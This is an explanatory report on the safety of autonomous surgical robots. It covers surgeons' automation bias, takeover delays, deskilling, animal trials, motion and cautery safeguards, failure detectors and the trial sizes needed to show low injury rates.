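Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an article in a newsletter for surgeons, summarises an experiment on this bias by Morais and colleagues, published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons judged suggested incisions drawn over 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The suggestions were mock-ups, and some were deliberately wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong ones (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct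 ones.

The sample is small, so 43 out of 71 is consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 72%, and the range is probably wider because the same 19 surgeons answered repeatedly. The surgeons' overall accuracy of 65.4% implies that about three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real system. The still images also didn't show the movement that helps surgeons tell one layer of tissue from another, and the surgeons had less reason to be careful because no patient was at risk.

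Some of these errors may have been misjudgements. The surgeons rejected 23% of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply deferring to the software. Experts also disagree about where to cut when no AI is involved. But the cause matters little to the patient, because the surgeon accepts the wrong suggestion either way.

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, 5% of them wrong, and surgeons accept them at the rates in this experiment:

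| | Proposed | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 950 | 731 | 219 |
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 761 | 239 |

The share of wrong actions among those accepted is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.606}{0.05 \times 0.606 + 0.95 \times 0.769} \approx 0.04$$

The surgeons' review therefore lowers the error rate from 5% to about 4%, and the surgeons reject 11 correct proposals for every wrong one they stop. Bringing the rate below 1% would take seven such reviewers in a row, each judging independently, and together they would reject 84% of the correct proposals.

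Small risks also add up over an operation. In this example, 3% of all proposals are both wrong and accepted. If a robot asked for approval 20 times, about the number of stitches STAR placed in each live pig, the surgeon would approve at least one wrong action in 46% of operations. The real figure could be higher, because surgeons may check less carefully when errors are rare, or lower, because moving images may make errors easier to see.

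### How other doctors respond to wrong advice

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on the standard scale of suspicion. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before making up their minds, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). The rate was 41.7% among the least experienced and 30.0% among the most experienced.

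This is well below the 60.6% in Morais and colleagues' experiment, but the gap doesn't show that surgeons are more gullible than radiologists, because the surgeons could only accept or reject a line, whereas the radiologists could choose among several ratings. Pesapane's test was also artificial in that half the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

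A good record can make people more trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Surgeons could come to trust a robot in the same way if it places its first ten clips perfectly.

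Explanations in words can mislead too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a test in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. The review reports that after seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. They had mostly erred by accepting reasoning that sounded plausible. A supervisor could likewise accept an English instruction from SRT-H that sounded sensible but named the wrong tube.

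### AI guidance in real operations

Surgeons have used AI overlays on patients, but the software only gave information while the surgeon operated. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes three gallbladder removals in 2021 during which several AI models labelled the phase, instruments and anatomy and assessed the critical view of safety. The software ran without a malfunction and the patients went home the same day. But the researchers hid its output from the surgeons, so it could not have affected the operations.

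*Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) tested software that assessed the critical view during surgery, with 18 surgeons at three hospitals. Scores for the view rose at all three hospitals after surgeons started using the software, and 15 of the surgeons improved. But the study compared scores before and after without a control group, so surgeons may have taken more care simply because someone was scoring them. The reported results do not include patient outcomes.

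*Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* reports one wound infection and one case of abdominal bleeding after 15 stomach operations that used a live overlay. Neither patient needed another operation. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the overlay helped or harmed anyone. It also reports that occasional labelling errors did not affect decisions because the surgeons kept making their own visual assessments. Morais and colleagues' results are a reason to test that claim by planting errors in a simulation instead of relying on surgeons' impressions.

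A randomised trial in Toronto, registered as NCT07186803, should give better evidence. University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a plan for 10 surgeons to perform five gallbladder removals each, with or without two AI models. One, GoNoGoNet, marks safe and unsafe zones, and the other assesses the critical view. Surgeons can switch the models off at any time. Reviewers who don't know which operations used AI will judge whether the surgeon achieved the critical view, which is the main outcome. The team will also check patients' records 30 days after surgery.

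The trial was due to finish in July 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a second trial, with 40 patients, that was due to finish in May 2026.

Neither trial is large enough to show whether AI prevents bile duct injuries. IHU Strasbourg puts the rate of these injuries at 0.3–1.5%, so a group of 25 patients would probably have none. A trial would need roughly 9,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. So researchers measure the critical view instead. This is a sensible substitute, but a better view does not guarantee that the surgeon cuts in the right place.

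None of these studies shows that AI guidance improves patient outcomes. They also don't show how well surgeons would supervise a robot that makes the cuts itself.

### How far does the instrument travel before the surgeon reacts?

A surgeon who has recognised a mistake still has to stop the robot, and the instrument keeps moving until then. At 50 mm per second, it travels 25 mm in half a second, several times the width of a typical cystic duct.

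| Instrument speed | Travel in 0.5 seconds | Travel in 2.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm per second | 1 mm | 5.4 mm |
| 10 mm per second | 5 mm | 27 mm |
| 50 mm per second | 25 mm | 135 mm |

Half a second is a reasonable guess for someone who is already watching closely with a foot on a stop pedal. The longer delay comes from an experiment at a surgical console, though the task was driving. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) fitted a research da Vinci console with a steering wheel, connected it to a driving simulator and tested fifteen licensed drivers.

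The simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant typed a message on a phone with their head outside the console. An alarm then sounded, and the participant had to look into the console and take control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped into the road and the car would reach them in three seconds. In the other two, the alarm was false.

Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to start steering or braking in runs without a collision and 2.82 seconds in runs with one, which was nearly all of the three-second warning. Many hit something, usually the kerb. Collisions were most common in a scenario with a false alarm and an oncoming car, so an unnecessary takeover can cause harm too.

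Reaction time did not predict who crashed. Levendovics and colleagues also measured situation awareness, or how well participants understood their surroundings, by asking questions such as what had caused the emergency. In the last two scenarios, participants with better awareness had fewer collisions. Awareness improved slightly with practice, but reaction time did not.

A surgeon who is already watching the robot should react faster than someone typing a message. But the surgeon may have more to work out, such as which tissue the jaws are holding and whether letting go would cause bleeding. The 2.7 seconds also covers only the time until the first movement of the controls, and regaining good control may take longer.

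More warning might help surgeons take over safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Levendovics and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A robot that predicts a problem should therefore alert the surgeon early, while there is still time to look around before taking over.

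There is little surgical data to replace these driving figures. Nagy and Haidegger's 2022 review found that researchers rarely assess the handover of control in surgical automation, even though time is its most crucial factor. One of the closer surgical experiments, Manzey and Luz's *Automation in Surgery* (2011), studied novices' situation awareness while they drilled into a model of the bone behind the ear. A navigation system could stop the drill near delicate structures, but the novices held the drill themselves throughout, so they never had to take over from a robot.

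Experienced supervisors may step in later than novices. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied robots moving through mapped spaces and found that experienced operators waited longer than novices, to give the robot more time to solve its own problem. Waiting makes sense when a robot is stuck near a wall or has missed a grasp, but not when it is about to cut the wrong duct.

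The table also suggests how slowly a supervised robot should move. If a vital structure is 5 mm from the instrument and the surgeon needs 2.7 seconds, the robot has to stay below about 1.9 mm per second in that direction. Slowing down doesn't solve the problem of the cut itself, because scissor blades need to move only a few millimetres to close. The surgeon's best chance to prevent a wrong cut is to check before the blades start moving.

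### Do surgeons lose the skill they need?

To take over, a surgeon must be able to do the robot's task. Most of the evidence on whether automation weakens doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and AI can mark growths called polyps.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of procedures without AI, about a fifth lower. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out polyps.

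The study was observational, so the fall might have had other causes. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

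| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse in the last period than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same. The study can't rule out a modest loss of skill, partly because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

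The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the doctors had stopped using AI and had to search for every polyp themselves again. Together, the results suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help little in surgery, because a robot's supervisor has to take over while automation is still in heavy use.

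Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors normally improve over that much time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

All these doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves. A robot that clips and cuts the duct would also take away surgeons' manual practice, so the colonoscopy results may understate the risk for them.

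### Learning to supervise without operating much

Trainees may face a bigger problem than experienced surgeons, because they could start supervising before they have mastered the operation. Suppose a trainee attends 100 gallbladder removals and the robot does the clipping in 90 of them, leaving the trainee to clip by hand in ten. Those ten will probably include the difficult cases that the robot couldn't finish, so the trainee would get the least practice on the straightforward cases that surgeons usually learn from.

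Teleoperated robots have already changed what trainees practise. Lazar and Ferzli (2024), in *Is the robotic revolution stunting surgical skills?*, point out that hand-held keyhole surgery has declined in the United States as robots have spread. If an autonomous robot breaks down, the person taking over might have to use hand-held instruments or open the abdomen, so supervisors would need to keep up those skills.

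Learning with AI doesn't always leave trainees worse off. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined the later, independent work of six colonoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. The study was small and retrospective, but it suggests that software can teach people what to look for.

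Whether a surgeon can catch the robot's mistakes and take over probably depends on how many of the decisions the software makes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that trainees who receive continuous step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without gaining a lasting understanding of the anatomy or of how to handle failures. It proposes checking whether they still perform well without the prompts.

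Hospitals could apply that test before letting anyone supervise. A candidate would perform the robot's task unaided, then take over from the robot partway through, starting from an unfamiliar position. Hospitals could also reserve some routine operations for surgeons to perform without the robot. This would use up some of the time that autonomy is meant to save, but otherwise the next generation of supervisors might never become good enough to take over.

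### Do the proposed remedies work?

**Showing uncertainty.** A robot could display its confidence level so that the surgeon knows when to check more carefully. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists this among possible remedies for automation bias, but doesn't test it. The display would help only if the confidence level were lower when the robot was wrong. Otherwise, it could make the surgeon more likely to accept a mistake.

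Pesapane's experiment tested a related remedy, coloured heatmaps that showed which parts of the mammogram had influenced the AI, but not how certain it was. With the heatmaps, radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases instead of 36.1%. This is the most promising result for any of the remedies, but the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in their third and last reading of the same mammograms. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the improvement, although the readings were at least a month apart.

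**Forced pauses.** A robot could stop before each irreversible action and show its proposal only after the surgeon has recorded an independent judgement. Pesapane's results suggest this might not help much. When radiologists read the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating, they changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% when the AI's rating came first.

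A pause would also give the surgeon more time, but the benefit is uncertain. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. They abandoned correct estimates after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Pauses might therefore reduce the size of surgeons' errors more than their frequency. A pause before a cut would still be worthwhile, because the surgeon would not have to rush to stop the scissors.

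Surgeons could practice supervising a simulated robot programmed to make occasional mistakes. They would learn what its failures look like, and trainers could measure how many the surgeons catch. The driving experiment gives this idea some support, because participants' awareness improved as they experienced more true and false alarms. But they did not react faster, and because the experiment had no comparison group, their awareness may have improved only because they were getting used to the simulator.

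Classroom teaching about AI is unlikely to be enough. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a test of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half of them then received advice with planted mistakes in three of six cases, and they still tended to follow it. The newsletter concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. But the test had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether training reduced the bias.

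Practice on a robot may work better than lectures. Trainees could practise taking over after staged mistakes like those in SRT-H's recovery demonstrations. To practise noticing mistakes as well, they would need to watch the robot work normally for long stretches, without knowing whether or when it would make one.

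## How are these systems tested, and what stops them when they go wrong?

Supervising surgeons miss some of a robot's mistakes, so developers need to find as many as possible beforehand and build in limits that work without the surgeon. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Seoul, describes both kinds of work in detail. It covers the training of a robot to remove the appendix, a small pouch attached to the large bowel, from the first recordings to operations on live rabbits.

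### Recording a surgeon's own instruments

The team recorded the movements of ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments, which are not normally tracked, by attaching a small sensor unit to each shaft, outside the body. A motion sensor measured the shaft's tilt and roll, a light-based distance sensor measured how far the instrument had slid through the port, and a magnetic sensor on the handle showed how far the jaws were open.

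In the first version, the sensors' tilt readings lagged by about 25 milliseconds and their depth readings by 349. The team measured these delays by having a robot arm move an instrument along a known path. Correcting each delay separately cut the depth error during movement from 2.69 to 1.36 mm.

Surgeons then recorded 533 attempts at the operation on two dead rabbits and, later, 849 usable attempts on four live ones. They rehearsed the cut many times on each animal and severed the appendix only at the end.

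### Thirty-one designs in a simulator

Researchers often choose between policies by their error on recordings. They hold back some demonstrations, give each policy the recorded images, and measure how far its movements differ from the surgeon's. This doesn't test how a policy deals with the results of its own movements, which it has to do in a closed-loop test, where each movement changes what the camera shows next.

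Yee and colleagues built a simulator from depth images of a dead rabbit's organs and tested 31 designs in it, with 16 runs of 15 seconds each. A run counted as a "full approach" if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue while keeping the instrument's shaft within 10 mm of the entry port. The shaft strayed beyond this limit when the robot pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor.

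The choice of image encoder, the part of the network that converts a camera image into numbers, made a large difference. The team compared ResNet-18, a small standard encoder, with DINOv3, a larger one already trained on general images. They also tried retraining DINOv3's last few layers on the surgical recordings.

| Image encoder | Error on recordings | Runs that broke the port limit | Full approaches |
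|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.145 | 88% | 12% |
| DINOv3, unchanged | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| DINOv3, last block retrained | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| DINOv3, last two blocks retrained | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| DINOv3, last three blocks retrained | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| DINOv3, last four blocks retrained | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Choosing by error alone would favor the last design in the table, which broke the limit in 11 of 16 runs. It would also favor ResNet-18 over the unchanged DINOv3, although ResNet-18 broke the limit 14 times and DINOv3 once. With only 16 runs per design, many of the smaller differences could be chance, but the difference between ResNet-18 and DINOv3 is too large for that.

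A likely explanation is that an encoder retrained on a small set of recordings fits those images closely but performs worse on the slightly different images that its own errors produce. The recordings can also contain a fault that the error measure can't detect. When the team trained the chosen design without correcting the sensor delays, its error fell from 0.148 to 0.138, but the share of runs in which it lifted the appendix also fell, from 81% to 19%. The recordings used for scoring presumably had the same mistimed depth readings, so a policy could match them well and still coordinate its movements badly.

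The team considered success as well as violations when choosing a design, because a robot that does nothing never breaks the limit. GR00T-H, the surgical model trained on Open-H, broke it in only 12% of runs but never closed its jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues report that the unchanged DINOv3 design never did either, which is hard to reconcile with its 44% rate of full approaches. They chose the design with one retrained block because it succeeded in 81% of runs, and accepted that it broke the limit in 19%. The success rate is probably somewhat inflated, since the best of 31 designs in a short test is likely to have had some luck.

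### From a dead rabbit to four live ones

The chosen design then ran on real robot arms, working on a dead rabbit for a total of about 18 minutes over 15 sessions. The shaft was never more than 0.23 mm from the port. If the design broke the limit in 19% of sessions, as the simulator predicted, there would be only a 4% chance of 15 sessions without a violation. The simulator therefore probably overestimated the risk for this design. It may still have ranked the designs correctly, but this wasn't tested because the others never ran on the real arms.

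The team then trained the design again from scratch on the recordings from live rabbits. They had fixed acceptance checks in advance, which they applied to episodes left out of training:

| Check | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False requests for cautery | At most 5% | 1.9% |
| Missed requests for cautery | At most 30% | 3.2% |
| Closed-loop gain, left and right arms | At least 0.80 | 0.86 and 0.82 |

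The policy also had to detect when the surgeon closed the jaws, and time this correctly. It makes sense to be stricter about false requests for cautery (cutting and sealing tissue with an electric current) than about missed ones, since a missed request delays the operation but a false one can burn the animal. Counting such events is more informative than averaging the error over every movement. But these checks again relied on recordings, and the simulator had tested the design, not the newly trained network that would operate on live animals.

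All four operations took place on one day. The surgeon placed the instruments, compared their starting positions with those in the demonstrations, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase it was in. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | – |
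| Cautery time | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | – |
| Largest deviation at the port | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | – |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |

In the fourth rabbit, the left arm started in an awkward joint position. A program that enforces the arm's joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the policy. That is fair when judging what the policy learned, but a hospital would still count this as a failed robotic operation. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

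The policy had learned four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. None of these includes tying or stapling the base of the appendix, which surgeons usually also do in people to keep the bowel from leaking.

The surgeon's keypress was a safeguard as well as an instruction, because the policy sees only the last fifth of a second and can't work out how far the operation has progressed. Software meant to recognise the phase from video agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of steps in the live rabbits, about what random guessing among four phases would achieve. On the dead rabbit, it typically jumped ahead to the cutting phase within about ten seconds. In the simulator, replacing the correct phase with a video-based estimate reduced full approaches from 81% to 25% and raised violations from 19% to 50%.

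### Limits on speed, force and place

The simplest automatic safeguards do not use the camera image. The controller in the rabbit study capped instrument speed at 50 mm per second, although the surgeons' demonstrations had reached 110. It was also set to abort if the shaft strayed 5 mm from the port. On the day of the live operations, the shaft strayed farther than that only while a person was teleoperating the arms.

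*RoboAssist* (2026) describes a robot that hands objects to the surgeon in the operating room. A separate program monitors the robot and treats abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking as unsafe. Because such a program is independent of the policy that controls the robot, it can still intervene when the policy goes wrong. But these three checks would not detect a surgical robot cutting slowly and gently through the wrong duct.

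Forbidden zones protect particular places. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a filter between the policy and the robot. The filter enforces a condition called a control barrier function, which in a simple form is

$$\dot{b} \ge -\gamma\, b$$

Here $b$ is the distance from the instrument's tip to the zone, $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which that distance changes, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the tip may approach at a given distance. If $\gamma$ is 5 per second, a tip 10 mm away may approach at up to 50 mm per second. At 1 mm, the limit is 5 mm per second, and at the boundary the tip may not approach at all. If the policy's movement would break the condition, the filter substitutes the closest movement that satisfies it.

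Hu and colleagues tested the filter on a research da Vinci robot that had to pick up a needle or piece of gauze, with a zone it was meant to avoid in its path. The policy entered the zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none with it.

The protection was less complete in simulation. The filter often reduced entries into the zone to zero, but in one needle-reaching task it only cut them from 92% to 17% of runs. It could also keep the robot from finishing its task. One policy picked up a needle in 99% of runs when allowed to cross the zone, but with the filter it picked up the needle without touching the zone in only 12%.

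Hu and colleagues prove that a robot starting outside the zone will stay outside if their model's errors stay within the measured bounds. The robot's entries into the zone in simulation suggest that this assumption sometimes failed. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) notes that such filters need an accurate model and at least one permitted movement. If the patient's breathing pushes a forbidden structure towards an instrument that has another forbidden structure behind it, there may be no permitted movement.

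The zones in these tests were also fixed spheres and cylinders that the researchers placed by hand, and the filter checked only the position of the instrument's tip. To protect a bile duct, someone would have to outline it correctly, and software would have to move the outline as the organ moved. If the outline is wrong, the robot can still cut the duct even when the filter enforces the outline perfectly.

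### When may the robot switch on the current?

In the rabbit study, the robot could fire the cautery only if five conditions held:

1. The policy's output for cautery exceeded a set threshold.
2. The policy requested it twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. The operator's safety interlock allowed it.

The second condition prevents a single bad image from triggering a burn, but adds a delay of about a fifth of a second. The third keeps open jaws from burning whatever they touch. The jaws were closed in all 108 measurements that the team took while the policy was using cautery.

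None of the conditions tests what tissue is between the jaws. If the robot had grasped a loop of bowel, the first four could all have been satisfied, and only the surgeon could have prevented the burn. A tissue check would need reliable image recognition, and the same study shows that such recognition can fail badly with an unfamiliar camera.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A robot could also detect when a situation is unlike those it was trained on. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several policies learn from the same demonstrations. The policies tend to compute similar movements for familiar images and different ones for unfamiliar images. When the movements differ too much, the system returns control to the surgeon. A filter on the robot's movements provides a second layer of protection. Empleo and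 colleagues tested the system only in a suturing simulator, with disruptions such as a dropped needle or a moved camera.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to failure. Failures that occur while the images look familiar are more dangerous. For example, a needle may slip from the robot's grip while each image looks normal on its own, because only the change between images is wrong.

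*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects failures from short sequences of images. The program learns from successful demonstrations how the image should change when the robot makes a given movement. During a task, it scores how poorly the actual change matches what it learned, and it raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

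The threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs of the policy. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the other 19 to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee does not hold if the next patient's tissue looks different from the tissue in those 19 runs.

The researchers tested the program on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a research da Vinci with synthetic tissue. The tests included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones:

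| What the detector checks | Camera | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between images, given the robot's movements | On the instrument | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Changes between images, given the robot's movements | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| Unusual single images | On the instrument | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Video, using a small general-purpose AI model | On the instrument | 17.8% | 16.2% |

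The choice of camera greatly affected the results. The instrument cameras used with SRT-H were too bulky to fit through keyhole ports, so the figure for the fixed camera may be a better guide to what a keyhole robot could achieve today. A laparoscope might do better than a fixed camera on a bench because it can get closer to the tissue.

The detector with the instrument camera also caught a smaller share of the failures that arose naturally (87.8%) than of those the researchers staged (98.7%). It took an average of 0.98 seconds to raise the alarm, and an instrument moving at 10 mm per second would travel almost 10 mm in that time. It detected simulated blood on the lens in less than a tenth of a second but took 3.4 seconds to detect an unusual starting position.

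If false alarms were independent and occurred in 2.5% of tasks, about 35% of operations with 17 tasks, as in SRT-H, would have at least one. A lower threshold would catch more failures but interrupt more operations.

Tampered images can also mislead learned policies, as Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed on practice models in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*.

### When stopping is unsafe

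The robot in the fourth rabbit stopped at the best possible time, before it had begun to operate. Stopping a few seconds later, with an instrument closing on a vessel, could have caused harm of its own. A handover plan therefore needs a response for each situation, for example:

| Situation | Danger of freezing | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument moving through open space | Little, unless the patient moves | Freeze |
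| Cautery firing | The current keeps burning the tissue | Cut the current at once, then hold still |
| Clamp half closed on an artery | It neither seals the artery nor frees it, and may tear the wall | Close it if the target is certain, otherwise hold and call the surgeon |
| Suction during bleeding | Blood covers the camera's view | Keep suctioning while the surgeon takes over |
| Scissors half closed on a duct | The blades may damage the duct as it moves | Open the blades, unless they have already cut into it |

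The clamp is the hardest case because closing it on the right vessel would stop the bleeding, but closing it on the wrong one could cut off an organ's blood supply. The alarm may have sounded because the software could no longer identify the vessel in the clamp.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a SAGES white paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), proposes requiring automatic shutdown triggers in high-risk autonomous systems. A developer would also need to specify what the instruments do after a shutdown is triggered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector doesn't address recovery, and they measured its delay by replaying recordings, so no robot had to stop in response.

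Developers could test what happens when a robot stops mid-operation by triggering stops at random moments, first in simulation and then on ex vivo tissue with fluid pumped through its vessels. They could measure how much fluid escapes and how long the surgeon takes to regain control. Animal tests would still be necessary, because the pumped fluid doesn't clot like blood and the tissue doesn't move with breathing.

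### What can eight successes prove?

SRT-H completed its tasks on all eight ex vivo gallbladders. To see how much that proves, suppose that a robot fails with probability $p$ in each case, independently. The chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

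A robot with a failure rate $p$ of about 31% would still have a 5% chance of completing all eight gallbladder cases without a failure. For larger numbers of cases, $p$ is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues' robot stayed out of the forbidden zone in all 10 trials, but its true rate of entering the zone could still be as high as 26%. The rabbit study had one failure in four, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

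Bile duct injuries are much rarer than that. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 737,908 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Among the 40% of patients set aside for the main comparison, 0.72% of those who had robotic surgery needed an operation to repair a bile duct injury, compared with 0.23% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons controlled these robots, so the figures don't measure how autonomous robots perform, but they show what injury rates an autonomous robot would have to match.

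The difference persisted among patients with similar risks. Even low-risk patients were injured more often with the robot (0.47%) than high-risk patients were without it (0.33%). Mullens and colleagues suggest that surgeons still learning to use the robot may account for some of the extra injuries. The study was observational. It covered only inpatients, so the rates may not apply to younger, healthier people who go home the same day.

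Other studies found no such difference. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites injury rates of 0.0–0.1% in more than 4,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons, and a meta-analysis of over a million non-elective operations that found no significant difference. Reports of zero injuries need the same caution as SRT-H's perfect score. *A single-center experience of over 600 cases of robotic cholecystectomy* reports no major bile duct injury in any of its three groups. One patient made up 0.8% of each of two groups, which implies about 125 patients in each. Zero injuries in 125 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 2.4%, more than three times the rate that worried Mullens and colleagues.

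The size of the trial depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Showing that an autonomous robot injures fewer than 0.72% of patients would take about 415 operations without an injury. That number would rise to about 1,000 for a benchmark of 0.3%, about 1,300 for 0.23%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

Even a very good robot could easily fail such a test, since one with a true injury rate of 0.1% would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. After one injury, the trial would need about 1,600 operations to exclude a rate above 0.3%. These figures also hold only if the robot stays the same throughout. If the developer retrains the policy after 600 operations, someone has to decide whether those 600 still count.

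### Simulated operating rooms

Researchers can run far more trials in simulation than in any hospital. In November 2026, Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, described how his group tests robots in digital copies of operating rooms (Health Data Management, *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms*, 2026). The group builds a three-dimensional model from recordings of a real room, then renders what a robot's cameras would see from any position.

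In Unberath's main example, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects left after an operation. The researchers tried many variations of the task in software, chose one version of the program, and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. Unberath also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder removal on a live pig.

Unberath argued that a robot that chooses its own movements needs different safety evidence from one that follows a fixed plan. With a fixed plan, as in some eye and bone surgery, engineers can mostly check how accurately and consistently the robot follows it. A robot that reacts to what it sees also needs tests across the range of anatomy, events and operating rooms it might encounter. A smaller number of simulated runs with varied anatomy, lighting and bleeding would therefore be more useful than a thousand runs on the same gallbladder.

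Simulated cases can't simply count towards the 1,000, because they measure the failure rate in the simulator. The rabbit simulator probably overestimated the real failure rate, but a simulator can also underestimate it, as the Open-H video simulator may. A room full of bottles is also much easier to simulate than tissue that stretches, tears and bleeds. Simulation is most useful for rejecting bad designs and finding situations to test on real tissue.

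### From the first patient to long-term monitoring

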